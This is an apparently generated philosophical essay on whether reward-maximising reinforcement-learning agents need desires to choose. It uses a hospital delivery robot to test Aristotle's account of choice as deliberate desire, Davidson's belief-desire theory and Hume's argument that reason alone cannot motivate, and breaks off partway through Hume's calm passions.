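# Whether Reward-Maximising Agents Need Desires in Order to Choose

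## What it means to ask whether choice needs desire

Whether an agent needs desires in order to choose is an old question in the philosophy of action, which studies how doing something differs from having it happen to you. Aristotle defined choice as a desire that results from deliberation, and David Hume held that reason alone never produces an action. The question now also arises for machines that select actions by calculation. Many of these machines use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, compares this task to that of a newcomer to London who finds her way with a map and some trial and error. The newcomer presumably wants to get somewhere, but it is less clear whether the program wants anything.

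Suppose a hospital delivery robot carrying a parcel to a ward reaches a junction. The left corridor is shorter but often full of trolleys. The robot's program computes a number for each corridor, 6 for the left and 8 for the right, and the robot turns right. Did it choose the right-hand corridor? Did it want to deliver the parcel, or want anything at all?

The numbers come from training. The designers wrote a reward function, a rule that gives the robot a number for what happens at each step, such as a large plus for a delivery, a small minus for every second that passes, and a large minus for a collision. Over many practice runs, the program built up a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action. The 6 and the 8 are such estimates. The robot's policy is the rule by which it selects an action in each situation, and here the policy is to take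 the corridor with the higher value. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a learning agent keeps adjusting its policy with experience to increase the reward it receives over time.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. Turning right earns the robot nothing at that moment and delays it by a few seconds. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) stresses that an action may leave the score unchanged and still be necessary for reaching a situation where high scores are available. Learning assigns credit for a later reward to the earlier actions that led to it, so a stretch of corridor that offers no reward itself can come to have a high value.

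A utility function, by contrast, assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected value (the average of the numbers, weighted by probability). An economist could watch the robot for a month, notice that it reliably risks a late parcel to avoid a broken one, and write down a utility function for it without opening the casing. That utility function may exist only in the economist's notebook, whereas the reward function is in the designers' training code and the value function is in the robot's memory.

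### Selecting and choosing

In the weakest sense, choosing means settling on one of several available actions. The robot chose in this sense, and so does a thermostat, which switches the heater on or off as the temperature changes. Researchers sometimes use the word this way. For example, *agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, says that a thermostat "can only choose heater output". The post describes goal-directed agents as doing more than this, because they do things for reasons.

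In the demanding sense, to choose is to settle on an action through deliberation and for a reason. Deliberation means considering the options, and what each would bring about, before acting. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits a similar idea to the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. A person who takes one of two identical pencils from a cup is only picking. She chooses when what she takes is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". This definition is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the robot chose. The difference between 6 and 8 certainly determined its turn, but whether that was a difference in preference is in dispute, and anyone who calls the numbers preferences at the outset has assumed the answer.

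Butlin finds it unappealing to say that thought governs a thermostat's output, even though the device has an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating. He argues that AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, meets the conditions for agency that the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed. Those conditions require that an internal state tracks some feature of the environment, and that the system learns to respond to that state partly because it tracks the feature. But a classifier doesn't pursue anything, since the label it gives to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions do affect what it encounters next, and its training favours actions that lead to reward later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and he takes it to be what makes reinforcement learners agents and classifiers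 mere tools.

The delivery robot passes Butlin's test, but whether it deliberates depends on what happens inside it at the junction. One robot might look up two stored numbers, while another, identical from the outside, might simulate both trips in an internal model of the building and compare the results. *Feedback is central to agency* draws a similar line between a thermostat, whose designers fixed its response in advance, and an autonomous car that searches for a plan in a simulation of its surroundings. Butlin (2023) goes further in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, and holds that reinforcement learners which search ahead with a model are capable of what one may reasonably call action for reasons.

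### Wanting with and without feeling

In the broad sense, a desire is any motivational state directed at some object or outcome, whether or not the agent feels it. A motivational state is an inner state that, together with beliefs, moves an agent to act. For example, a woman gets out of her chair because she wants tea and believes the kettle is in the kitchen. Pettit (1998) observes in *Desire* that an account like this "characterizes desire by function, not by the presence of any particular feeling". In the narrow sense, a desire is a passion, which is a felt want or emotion such as a craving or a dread.

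The robot's comparison of 6 with 8 does not suggest that it had a passion for delivering parcels. Whether it felt anything is a different question, which needs its own evidence. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what a system would need, besides consciousness, to have experiences that feel good or bad.

The robot is much more likely to count as having a desire in the broad sense, though this depends on which theory of desire one holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theories tie desire to action. On a common version, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The belief condition excludes mere tics, since a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but has no desire to. It arguably excludes the thermostat too, because the thermostat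 keeps sending its signal when the heater is disconnected, whereas the robot goes left if someone blocks the right-hand corridor. So there is a decent case that the robot has a desire, provided that something inside it counts as a belief.

The answer changes under other theories of desire. If desiring an outcome is being disposed to take pleasure in it, the robot probably desires nothing. If the philosopher Timothy Schroeder is right that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, then a robot in training seems close to a clear example of something with desires, and a system that could neither move nor feel might be too. The encyclopedia entry acknowledges that this last consequence is hard to accept.

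Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, thinks philosophers have been too quick to call bare goal states desires. On his account, when a person imagines an outcome, the brain's valuation networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and that response becomes part of how she represents the outcome. A desire is a representation with pleasure built into it. (He allows that pleasure can be unconscious, so even this view doesn't make every desire a passion.) For Carruthers, a desire represents how good or bad an outcome would be for the creature, and it can be accurate or inaccurate, much as a belief can. He rejects a common way of telling desires from beliefs by their direction of fit, on which a belief is at fault when it fails to match the world, while a desire remains unsatisfied until the world changes to match it. The robot's 8 resembles a desire in this respect, because it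 is both an estimate, which a week of unexpected crowds could prove wrong, and what sends the robot to the right.

Watching what the robot does may not settle the matter, for reasons Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Any system with outputs can pass for goal-directed under some description. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal. Similarly, if one tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, a function that gives zero for everything is consistent with whatever the system does. Abel and colleagues conclude that a verdict on agency always depends on prior commitments that they call arbitrary, including where the system's boundary lies and what counts as a meaningful goal.

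Whether a robot counts as wanting something may depend on a prior commitment about how to describe it, but some commitments are better than others. Describing the robot as trying to deliver a parcel helps us predict that it will take a detour when its route is blocked, whereas describing a rock as trying to convince onlookers that it is a rock doesn't help us predict where it will roll. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as one possible way to choose among descriptions. Their argument does establish that, without some such principle, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the robot wants anything.

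### Four meanings of "need"

Even when people agree on what choice and desire are, "choice needs desire" can mean four different things. People often prove the claim in one sense and then assert it in another.

The claim may be about the concept of choice. Perhaps choice includes desire, as being a widow includes having been married. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition has this result if preferences are desires, because under it nobody without preferences can choose. Philosophical argument and imagined cases are the right kinds of evidence here, and one coherent description of someone who chooses but wants nothing would refute the claim. Carruthers, in *Which actions?*, regards such methods as bankrupt for finding out about the mind. His objection has force against anyone who infers how brains or robots work from the meaning of "choose", but much less against someone who only wants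 to know what follows from calling an event a choice.

The claim may also concern a formal theory. Decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, can't recommend a corridor without some ranking of the outcomes. The evidence for this consists of axioms and proofs, which establish what inputs the theory needs. As the philosopher Schwarz points out, theorists often start from utility or preference, although a person who prefers coffee to peppermint tea will have some reason for it, such as the taste or the caffeine. Dietrich and List (2009) likewise find that formal rational choice theory doesn't address the role of reasons. A theorem might therefore show that the robot's selections must fit a ranking to be consistent, without showing whether the ranking causes those selections or only describes them.

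A third claim, a biological one, is that a brain may be unable to produce action without certain processes. In mammals, the leading candidates involve the chemical messenger dopamine. The evidence comes from experiments and injuries that show what an animal or a patient still does after a process has failed. Such evidence can show what rats and people need, but it has no direct bearing on a machine that has no dopamine. Researchers also need to be careful about what exactly has been lost, since rats without a working dopamine reward system apparently still enjoy tastes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire.

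The remaining claim is about engineering. Perhaps nobody can build a competent agent without giving it something that functions like a desire. A single robot that found its way around the hospital with no inner state directed at any outcome would refute this claim, while a hundred failed attempts to build one would only make it more likely. But the engineer needs a theory of desire to tell whether a successful robot contains anything like one.

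### The standard theory of action

Most later arguments about choice and desire defend or attack what philosophers call the standard theory of action. It holds, roughly, that an intentional action is an event caused and explained by a belief and a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* credits the groundwork to Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". At the time, many philosophers believed that a person's reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

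Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets out the argument in two steps, starting with what a reason is. A man flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. He lit the room intentionally but didn't mean to alert the burglar, and the difference seems to lie in what he wanted and believed. So Davidson takes a reason for an action to consist of a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. "Pro-attitude" is his term for any favourable attitude, from a passing urge to a sense of duty.

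The second step is that this pair causes the action. Suppose a nephew visits his rich aunt. He is fond of her and also hopes to inherit, so he has two reasons for going, but he may have gone for only one of them. According to Davidson, the reason the nephew acted on is the one that caused the visit. Davidson's main argument is that no rival account explains the "because" in "he went because he was fond of her". This argument is only as good as the search for rival accounts, but critics have found it hard to answer.

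Davidson claimed only to have found necessary conditions for intentional action, and one of his examples shows why. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he never chose to let go. A desire and a belief have to cause an action in the right way for it to be intentional, and philosophers have had great trouble saying what that way is. The example shows that desire and belief are not enough for choice, but it does not show that choice is possible without them.

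To apply the theory to the robot, we would look for one state that directs it towards delivery and another that represents the right-hand corridor as the better route. Dennett holds that we can appropriately attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious obstacle to attributing them to artificial systems. Most defenders of the standard theory require more than this, namely real inner states with the right content, and it is far from obvious that a robot has any. The theory still shapes AI research. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make action grounded in beliefs and desires one of their three criteria for agency in computational systems.

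Choosing is itself an action, which creates difficulties for the theory. If an intentional action requires an intention to do that very thing, then deciding to turn right would require a prior intention to decide to turn right, and an agent with that intention would already have made the choice. The philosopher Alfred Mele suggests that the agent needs only an intention to decide which way to turn. A nurse at the junction would then have a motive for making up her mind as well as one for reaching the ward. The robot compares its two numbers because its program runs the comparison at every junction, and it would be a stretch to call that a motive for making up its mind.

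Some critics think the theory covers too little of what people do. Carruthers lists habits, the fine movements of skilled performers and the sudden turn to run from a threat. A professional tennis player may begin his return before he is conscious of where the serve is going, and later explain that he saw the spin and decided to drive the ball down the line. If Carruthers is right, people often act without any decision based on beliefs and desires. But nobody deliberates in these cases, so they count against the claim that all action needs desire but not against the claim that choice in the demanding sense needs it.

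John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon challenge that claim more directly. They hold that a judgement about what is good, or about what one has reason to do, can move a person to act without a prior desire. A defender of the standard theory can answer that a judgement with this power is a desire in the broad sense, and Davidson counted moral views among the pro-attitudes. This answer works, but the more broadly we define "desire", the closer "choice needs desire" comes to meaning only that something must move whoever chooses.

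## Aristotle on choice as deliberate desire

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle defined choice as a kind of desire. He argued for this definition, described how a desire becomes a choice, and tried to explain what desire does inside an animal's body. He used "desire" in nearly its broadest sense, but his conditions for choice are much harder to meet than the word suggests.

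### Three kinds of desire

Aristotle distinguishes three kinds of desire. Suppose a man at a dinner party wants another glass of wine, wants to get back at a guest who has just mocked him, and wants to stay healthy. The desire for wine is an appetite (*epithumia*), which aims at pleasure. The desire to get even comes from spirit (*thumos*), which some translators call "anger" and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025) describes as the desire for honour and social recognition. The desire for health is a wish (*boulēsis*), a rational desire for an end he regards as good.

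The Greek word for all three is *orexis*. Some English translations use "appetite" for desire in general, but here the word always means the desire for pleasure.

### What choice is not

Aristotle approaches choice by way of voluntary action. An action is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. A sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily, although nobody would throw it away in calm weather. A man whom the wind carries off does not. By this standard children and animals act voluntarily, and so do adults who act on the spur of the moment, but Aristotle holds that none of them chooses. (In a later book he denies that animals act at all. Bermúdez, in *Can reason establish the goals of action?*, removes the contradiction by distinguishing a broad kind of agency, which animals share, from a narrow kind that belongs only to human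 adults.)

Other thinkers had identified choice with appetite, spirit, wish or some kind of opinion, and Aristotle rejects each of these. Animals have appetite and spirit but don't choose, so neither can be choice. A weak-willed man who drinks the wine he had resolved to refuse also acts on appetite and against his choice, while a self-controlled man does the reverse. Aristotle adds that appetite can oppose choice but not another appetite. That is doubtful, since a man who is both tired and hungry may want to sleep and to eat. But if people can act on appetite against their choice, the two differ, whether or not appetites can oppose each other.

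Wish is closer to choice, but a person can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, and would sound silly claiming to have *chosen* either. People choose only what they think they can bring about by their own efforts. They also wish for ends and choose the means to them, as when a man wishes to be healthy and chooses to take walks for his health.

Aristotle gives several reasons why choice is not a kind of opinion. We have opinions about everything, including eternal truths that no one could change. Opinions are true or false, while choices are good or bad. Some people have fairly good opinions about what they should do but still choose badly out of vice. Aristotle also observes that we choose *to* take or avoid something, but nobody believes *to* take something. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, thinks this grammatical point is important. He concludes from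 it that the object of a choice is an act, whereas the object of a belief is something that could be true. This resembles the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires. But Aristotle also thinks that a choice can be correct or incorrect, and Price takes a correct choice to be one that agrees with true reasoning.

Aristotle recognises only appetite, spirit and wish as kinds of desire. He has now denied that choice is any of these, yet in the next chapter he calls it a desire. The likely explanation is that a choice begins as a wish and becomes something more specific. In his short treatise *On the Motion of Animals*, "purpose" (another translation of the word for choice) belongs to both intellect and desire. Intellect contributes the deliberation involved in choosing.

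### How deliberation reaches a first step

Aristotle holds that people deliberate only about things that are in their power and whose outcome is uncertain. Nobody deliberates about the solstices or finding treasure, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. Navigation requires more deliberation than gymnastics because people have worked out its rules less exactly. The past is not in anyone's power either, so nobody chooses to have sacked Troy.

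Deliberation starts from an end and works backwards. Suppose a doctor wants to cure a patient who is dangerously cold. He takes that goal for granted and asks how to achieve it. She needs warmth, which he could provide with a fire or with blankets. When there are several ways to reach an end, Aristotle says, we look for the easiest and best, so the doctor settles on blankets. He then asks how to get them. There are some in the next room, and he can simply walk there, so he stops deliberating, and the last step he worked out is the first he takes. Aristotle compares this to the way a geometer analyses a figure to find out how to construct it.

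The search can also fail. If the doctor needs money for a drug and can't get any, he gives up that line of thought. Help from friends counts as being in his power, since he sets it in motion. Some questions are settled by looking rather than by deliberating, such as whether this is bread and whether it has baked properly. If we had to deliberate about those too, we would never finish.

Aristotle says in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*) that a deliberator needs a single standard for comparing alternatives, because a person pursues whatever is greater. The deliberator must also be able to combine several mental images into one. He thinks all animals capable of desire have some form of imagination, but only those capable of calculation can use it in this way.

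Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power", because once we have decided by deliberating, we desire in accordance with our deliberation. For example, a doctor has made a choice once he has settled on walking to the next room. The Greek word, *prohairesis*, suggests taking one thing "before" others. Price argues from the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other major work on ethics, that this means taking one thing in preference to another, rather than taking the means before reaching the end. A choice therefore involves both the alternatives that the agent turns down and the end for which he acts.

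It also follows that deliberation doesn't create the doctor's desire from nothing. He came to want to fetch the blankets because he wanted to cure the patient. If he had worked out that blankets were the best way to warm her but had no wish to cure her, he would not have chosen anything.

### Why intellect alone moves nothing

Aristotle returns to choice in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says that action originates in choice, and choice in desire together with reasoning about how to reach an end. He writes that intellect itself "moves nothing" unless it aims at an end. David Hume later defended a similar thesis about reason. Aristotle describes choice as "either desiderative reason or ratiocinative desire", that is, reason that desires or desire that reasons, and he doesn't say which description is better.

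On this view a choice can go wrong in two ways. A poisoner may reason well about how to kill his uncle, but what he wants is wrong. A kind but ignorant doctor may want the right thing and reason badly about how to get it. For a choice to be good, the reasoning must be true, the desire must be right, and the desire must be for the very thing that the reasoning supports.

Aristotle argues in *De Anima* that intellect can't produce movement by itself. He asks what makes animals move from place to place and eliminates the candidates one at a time. He rules out the capacity for nutrition and growth because plants have it and stay where they are, and perception because some animals perceive things but never leave the spot. He assumes that nature does nothing in vain, so if plants or stationary animals had the power to move about, they would also have the organs for it.

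The next candidate is intellect. Purely theoretical thinking has nothing to do with pursuing or avoiding things. A man can think about something frightening without telling himself to be afraid, although his heart may pound. Even when he does tell himself to do something, he may not do it, since weak-willed people act on their desires instead. Finally, a doctor who knows how to heal isn't always healing, so when he does heal, something besides his medical knowledge must be responsible.

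Yet desire doesn't seem to be enough either. Self-controlled people who strongly desire wine still leave it in the glass, because they follow their intellect.

Intellect and desire both appear to be sources of movement, but Aristotle gives two reasons for putting desire first. First, practical thinking begins from an object of desire, so the doctor thinks about blankets only because he wants to achieve something. Second, intellect never produces movement without desire, because anyone who acts on a calculation also acts on a wish, and a wish is a desire. Desire, however, can move people against their calculations. Aristotle concludes that only one capacity moves animals, the capacity for desire.

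According to Aristotle, desire is set going by its object, which causes movement without moving. When a thirsty dog walks to a stream, the water is the unmoved mover, the dog's desire is a mover that is itself in motion, and the dog is the thing that moves. The object doesn't have to be truly good, since something that only appears good has the same effect, but it must be something the animal can get or do.

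A stream can't move a dog that hasn't noticed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore identifies the first mover as the animal's awareness of the object, whether in perception, imagination or thought. Bermúdez adds that the object attracts an animal only to the extent that the animal experiences it as pleasant. Aristotle noticed, for instance, that food smells pleasant when we are hungry but not when we are full. So although desire moves an animal, cognition has to present something for the animal to desire.

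The doctor's case shows that knowledge isn't sufficient for action, but it doesn't show that desire is the missing ingredient, since a doctor who isn't healing may be asleep or have nobody to treat. The weak-willed man is better evidence that action requires desire, because he has the knowledge and the opportunity and still fails to do what he tells himself to do. But his case is compatible with the view that intellect sometimes moves people on its own and sometimes appetite overrides it.

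The crucial case is therefore the self-controlled person, who seems to act on intellect against desire. Aristotle says that this person acts on a wish, which he treats as a real state that can exist without any calculation. He says that wishes can be for impossible things, which nobody who deliberates sensibly will try to bring about. The *Politics* also says, as Bermúdez points out, that children have wishes from birth, before they can reason. So it is a substantive claim that every self-controlled act involves a wish, whereas it would be true by definition if "wish" just meant whatever moves someone who acts on a calculation. *De Anima* contains little evidence for this claim. It says that intellect is never *found* producing movement without desire, but someone who thinks that a judgement can move a person directly will say that self-controlled acts are examples of intellect doing so.

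### Desire as heating and chilling

In *On the Motion of Animals* (*De Motu Animalium*), Aristotle explains how desire could move an animal's body, for instance when a dog sees a stream. He says that sensations, images and ideas heat or chill parts of the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, something pleasant tends to produce heat and something painful tends to produce a chill, and Aristotle identifies these reactions with the bodily side of desire. The heat or cold makes the connate *pneuma*, a gas-like substance near the heart, expand or contract. This produces the force that works the tendons, which move the limbs. A tiny change around the heart can have large effects elsewhere, just as a slight shift of the rudder swings a ship's prow a long way.

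The encyclopedia entry stresses that a desire includes an awareness of its object as well as a change of temperature. Being chilled by the wind doesn't by itself make a man want to avoid anything.

Aristotle compares the process to an automatic puppet, in which a small movement releases the levers and strings and sets the whole figure in motion. An animal's bones are like the levers and its tendons are like the strings. He also mentions a toy wagon that a child drives straight ahead but that travels in a circle because its wheels differ in size. Both comparisons help to explain how a complicated movement can follow quickly from a small cause without further thought. But unlike the parts of a puppet, which he says don't change in quality, the parts of an animal grow and shrink as they warm and cool, and sensations and ideas cause those changes. Aristotle takes this heating and cooling to be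 the bodily side of desire, so the puppet lacks what he thinks moves the animal.

This treatise also contains his best-known examples of how desire and cognition combine. An animal wants to drink, perceives that this is drink, and drinks at once. A man needs a covering, a coat is a covering, and so he makes a coat. Scholars call these practical syllogisms because Aristotle compares them to a proof with two premises and a conclusion. One premise is that something is good, the other is that it is possible, and the conclusion is an action. Scholars have traditionally read them as a model of deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that they describe what sets off movement in any animal, whether or not it has deliberated. That fits the thirsty animal much better, since it doesn't deliberate. If this is right, desire triggers human and animal action in the same way, and deliberation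 is a more elaborate way for people to find something to desire.

In the same treatise, Aristotle limits the claim that thought moves nothing. A frightening thought can make a person's heart pound even though he has no desire for it to pound and may want it to stop. According to the encyclopedia entry, Aristotle explains such movements by cognition and bodily conditions alone. So thought without desire can move parts of the body, but it can't make the whole animal move from place to place.

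No one now accepts Aristotle's theory that warm gas near the heart moves our limbs. But his definition of choice doesn't mention heat, so a reader can reject the physiology and keep the definition. The two support different kinds of need for desire. The definition makes desire part of what choice is, while the physiology is a theory about what it takes to move an animal's body.

### Why a choice needs a character

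In Book VI Aristotle says that choice can't exist without "a moral state", by which he means a state of character, or a settled tendency to want and feel certain things. Intellect isn't enough, because two people can be equally good at working out how to get what they want but want very different things. A miser and a generous man who reason equally well will make different choices when they meet the same beggar.

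Aristotle holds that a person wishes for what seems good to him, which depends on his character. He compares this to the way health affects what suits us and how things taste. Truly wholesome food suits a healthy body, but different things suit a sick one, and a sick person may misjudge what is bitter or sweet. Similarly, a good man wishes for what is truly good, while a bad man may wish for anything. People acquire their characters by repeatedly acting in certain ways, much as athletes train for a contest, and Aristotle holds them partly responsible for the result.

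Aristotle also says that choices reveal character better than actions do. Suppose two men drink too much at a party. One is self-indulgent and thinks that enjoying himself is how one ought to live, so he chooses to get drunk. The other is weak-willed and drinks against his choice, even though he thinks he should stop. Their actions look the same, but only the self-indulgent man's drinking expresses his view of how to live.

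The weak-willed man causes a difficulty for the definition because he may plan carefully how to get his wine, working out which guest is leaving early and which bottle the host won't miss. Aristotle admits that such a man can calculate correctly and get what he set out to get. The man then desires something in his power and has deliberated about it, but Aristotle still says that he acts contrary to choice. Price infers that the definition leaves out a requirement that the deliberation behind a choice be for the sake of acting well, with the agent's own idea of happiness or living well (*eudaimonia*) as its ultimate end. The self-indulgent man meets this requirement because he acts on a sincere, though mistaken, idea of living well.

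The chapter that defines choice contains no such restriction, which may mean that Aristotle uses the word in two ways. Vigo, in *Deliberación y decisión según Aristóteles*, distinguishes deliberate choices whose goal lies within a particular situation from choices that serve a person's longer-term goals. The weak-willed man could then choose in the first sense while acting against a choice about how to live. This distinction makes the texts easier to reconcile, but choices about how to live best explain why Aristotle ties choice to character.

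### Whether we can deliberate about ends

Aristotle says we deliberate about what contributes to ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. If so, people must get their ends some other way, and scholars disagree about how.

Many passages in Aristotle suggest that character and desire set the ends and that reason only works out how to achieve them. Hämäläinen's *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value* collects several, including Aristotle's claims that virtue makes the end correct while practical wisdom makes the means correct, and that virtue, natural or habituated, teaches the right belief about starting points, rather than reasoning. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, as Bermúdez notes, he compares ends to the hypotheses that a theoretical argument has to assume. The philosopher Jessica Moss has revived this reading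 and added an explanation of how character sets ends. On her account, someone who has grown up enjoying generous acts comes to imagine them as pleasant, so they appear good to her before she has reasoned about them.

The main difficulty for Moss is that Aristotle also says that the desires we share with animals should obey reason, and that no one can be good in the strict sense without practical wisdom. Moss can reply that we need reason to pursue good ends, though not to recognise them. Hämäläinen doubts this, because Aristotle says that finding the right way to act isn't easy, and not everyone can do it, whereas anyone can recognise something pleasant. And if reason doesn't help determine our ends, it seems odd that Aristotle wrote a whole treatise arguing about what the best human life is. But that objection is weaker than it looks, since Aristotle thought such arguments help only people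 who have already acquired good habits.

Rationalist interpreters, such as John Cooper and Terence Irwin, believe that reason helps to set our ends. Hämäläinen defends them by pointing out that reason can do more than deliberate. Aristotle denies that we *deliberate* about ends, but he could still allow that we recognise good ends by a kind of intellectual insight. In Book VI he says that intuitive reason (*nous*) grasps first principles. Other rationalists appeal to wish, which they regard as a desire that belongs to reason from the start.

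This is a fair reading of the remark about doctors, but it fits other passages less well. Aristotle traces people's views of the good to their habits, and Bermúdez observes that Aristotle never describes a vicious person who reasons his way to better ends. Appealing to wish doesn't help much either if newborn children have wishes. Irwin even says that Aristotle was wrong to deny that we can reason about ethical first principles, which comes close to admitting that the text counts against Irwin's own reading.

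David Wiggins suggests a different approach, which depends on what "contributes to" an end. The Greek phrase literally means "the things towards the end", and it may cover more than causes. For example, a woman who wants to be a good friend to a man in hospital has to decide whether that means visiting every day or leaving him to rest. She is working out what friendship amounts to in this situation, not choosing a tool for producing it, and on Wiggins's reading this is deliberation too.

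There is some good evidence that Aristotle thought we deliberate about what a good life consists of. He says that people with practical wisdom deliberate well about what contributes to the good life in general, and it is hard to see how they could do that without asking what such a life is. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, also appeals to the claim that choices reveal character. He thinks this makes sense only if choices reflect different ideas of the human end, so that a self-indulgent man's choices show his mistaken idea of it.

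But many of Aristotle's examples of ends aren't vague. Bermúdez lists health, wealth and pleasure, and adds that if ends resemble the axioms of geometry, they must be definite enough for something to follow from them. Moss argues that a person who specifies an end only makes explicit what already appeared good to her. Wiggins's reading is also hard to reconcile with the remark in *De Anima* that we compare options by a single standard, since it isn't clear what standard the woman would use to decide which of two pictures of friendship is better.

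On balance, the texts seem to favour the view that character supplies our ends, though Wiggins seems right about vaguer ends, such as living well. Aristotle can hold both views without contradiction, because an agent must already have an end in order to specify it. Bermúdez also looks for a middle way, in which reason keeps its authority over the rest of the soul but doesn't set goals directly.

The dispute has limited bearing on whether choice needs desire. If the rationalists are right, a person can acquire an end by thinking, but she then acquires a wish, which is a kind of desire. None of these interpreters challenges the claim that someone who wants nothing has nothing to deliberate towards. They disagree about whether reason could ever give someone a first desire.

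To choose in Aristotle's sense, then, an agent must meet the following conditions:

1. The agent moves itself, and it knows the particular circumstances in which it is acting.
2. It wishes for an end that seems good to it.
3. It can do something towards that end by its own efforts, and the outcome is still open.
4. It deliberates from the end back to an act that it can perform, and if there are several possibilities it compares them by a single standard.
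5. It settles on that act in preference to the alternatives and for the sake of the end.
6. It desires to perform the act as a result of this deliberation. Merely concluding that the act would be best is not enough.
7. Its wish comes from a settled character. If Price is right, the agent must also be aiming at its own idea of living well, which rules out the clever plans of the weak-willed.

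## Hume's argument that reason alone cannot choose, and the replies

Aristotle thought that intellect moves people only when they already have an end in view. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He examined what reason does and argued that none of it could move anyone to act. His argument takes up only a few pages of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and philosophers still disagree about nearly every step.

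### Why reason cannot start an action

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume sets out to prove that reason alone never motivates an action and can never oppose a passion. He denies that reason and passion fight for control of a person, which is how earlier moralists described them when urging readers to side with reason.

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration finds relations between ideas, as arithmetic does. Probable reasoning uses experience to discover matters of fact, above all what causes what. A merchant uses arithmetic to add up his accounts with a supplier so that he can learn what sum will settle his debt. Hume concludes that demonstration affects what people do only by guiding their beliefs about causes and effects.

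Those beliefs don't move anyone by themselves. Suppose a man learns that a button rings a bell in a house across the street. If he cares about neither the button nor the bell, he will keep walking. If his daughter is in the house and he wants her home for dinner, he will go and press the button. Hume says that the prospect of pleasure or pain, rather than reasoning, makes us want or avoid a thing. In his account, reasoning directs this impulse by showing us the thing's causes and effects, which we then come to want or avoid as well.

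The argument runs as follows:

1. Reason does nothing except discover relations between ideas and matters of fact.
2. A relation between ideas affects action only by helping us to discover causes and effects.
3. Knowing that one thing causes another moves us only if we already care about one of them.
4. Since reason only discovers such connections, it can't make us care about the things they connect.
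5. Therefore reason alone never produces an action.

The example of the man at the button makes it hard to deny that causal knowledge guides choice only in someone who already cares about something. The weak point is Hume's claim that his list covers everything reason can do. He doesn't defend that claim in this passage, and a philosopher who thinks reason can also discover that something is good, or that we ought to do it, will reject it. So the argument shows that working out means is useless to someone who has no ends, but it doesn't show that nobody could find an end by reasoning.

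Hume then argues that reason can't restrain a passion. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also produce an action when no passion stood in the way, which he has just denied. So when a dieter refuses a slice of cake, some other passion must have restrained him. This is what Hume means when he calls reason "the slave of the passions". The inference is good, but it depends on his earlier conclusion that reason alone can't produce an action.

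Hume also argues from the nature of passions. A belief is a kind of copy of the world, so it can be false, but he thinks a passion copies nothing. In his view, being angry no more refers to something else than being thirsty or over five feet tall does, so anger can't conflict with the truth. This is implausible about anger, since people are angry with someone about something. But a weaker claim, that a desire isn't mistaken when the world doesn't match it, avoids this objection and supports much of the same conclusion. A farmer who wants rain has a desire with an object, but he isn't mistaken when the sky stays clear.

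Hume concludes that we can criticise a passion as unreasonable only when a false judgement accompanies it. I may long for a fruit because I think it delicious, and the longing stops when you convince me that it isn't. But someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched need not have made any such error, and Hume accepts that the preference is not contrary to reason. Critics take this as a sign that Hume's account of reason leaves something out. He can reply that we may call the preference monstrous without claiming that it rests on an error in reasoning.

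### Calm passions

An obvious objection to Hume's argument is that people often do what they think best without feeling much. A father who saves every month for his children's schooling may feel no more emotion than he does when he checks a train timetable.

Hume answers that some passions are calm. They "produce little emotion in the mind", and we know them mainly by their effects. Some are instincts, such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. Others belong to a general appetite for what is good and aversion to what is bad. Because reasoning also happens without noticeable emotion, people who judge by how things feel mistake these passions for reason. Hume describes strength of mind as calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

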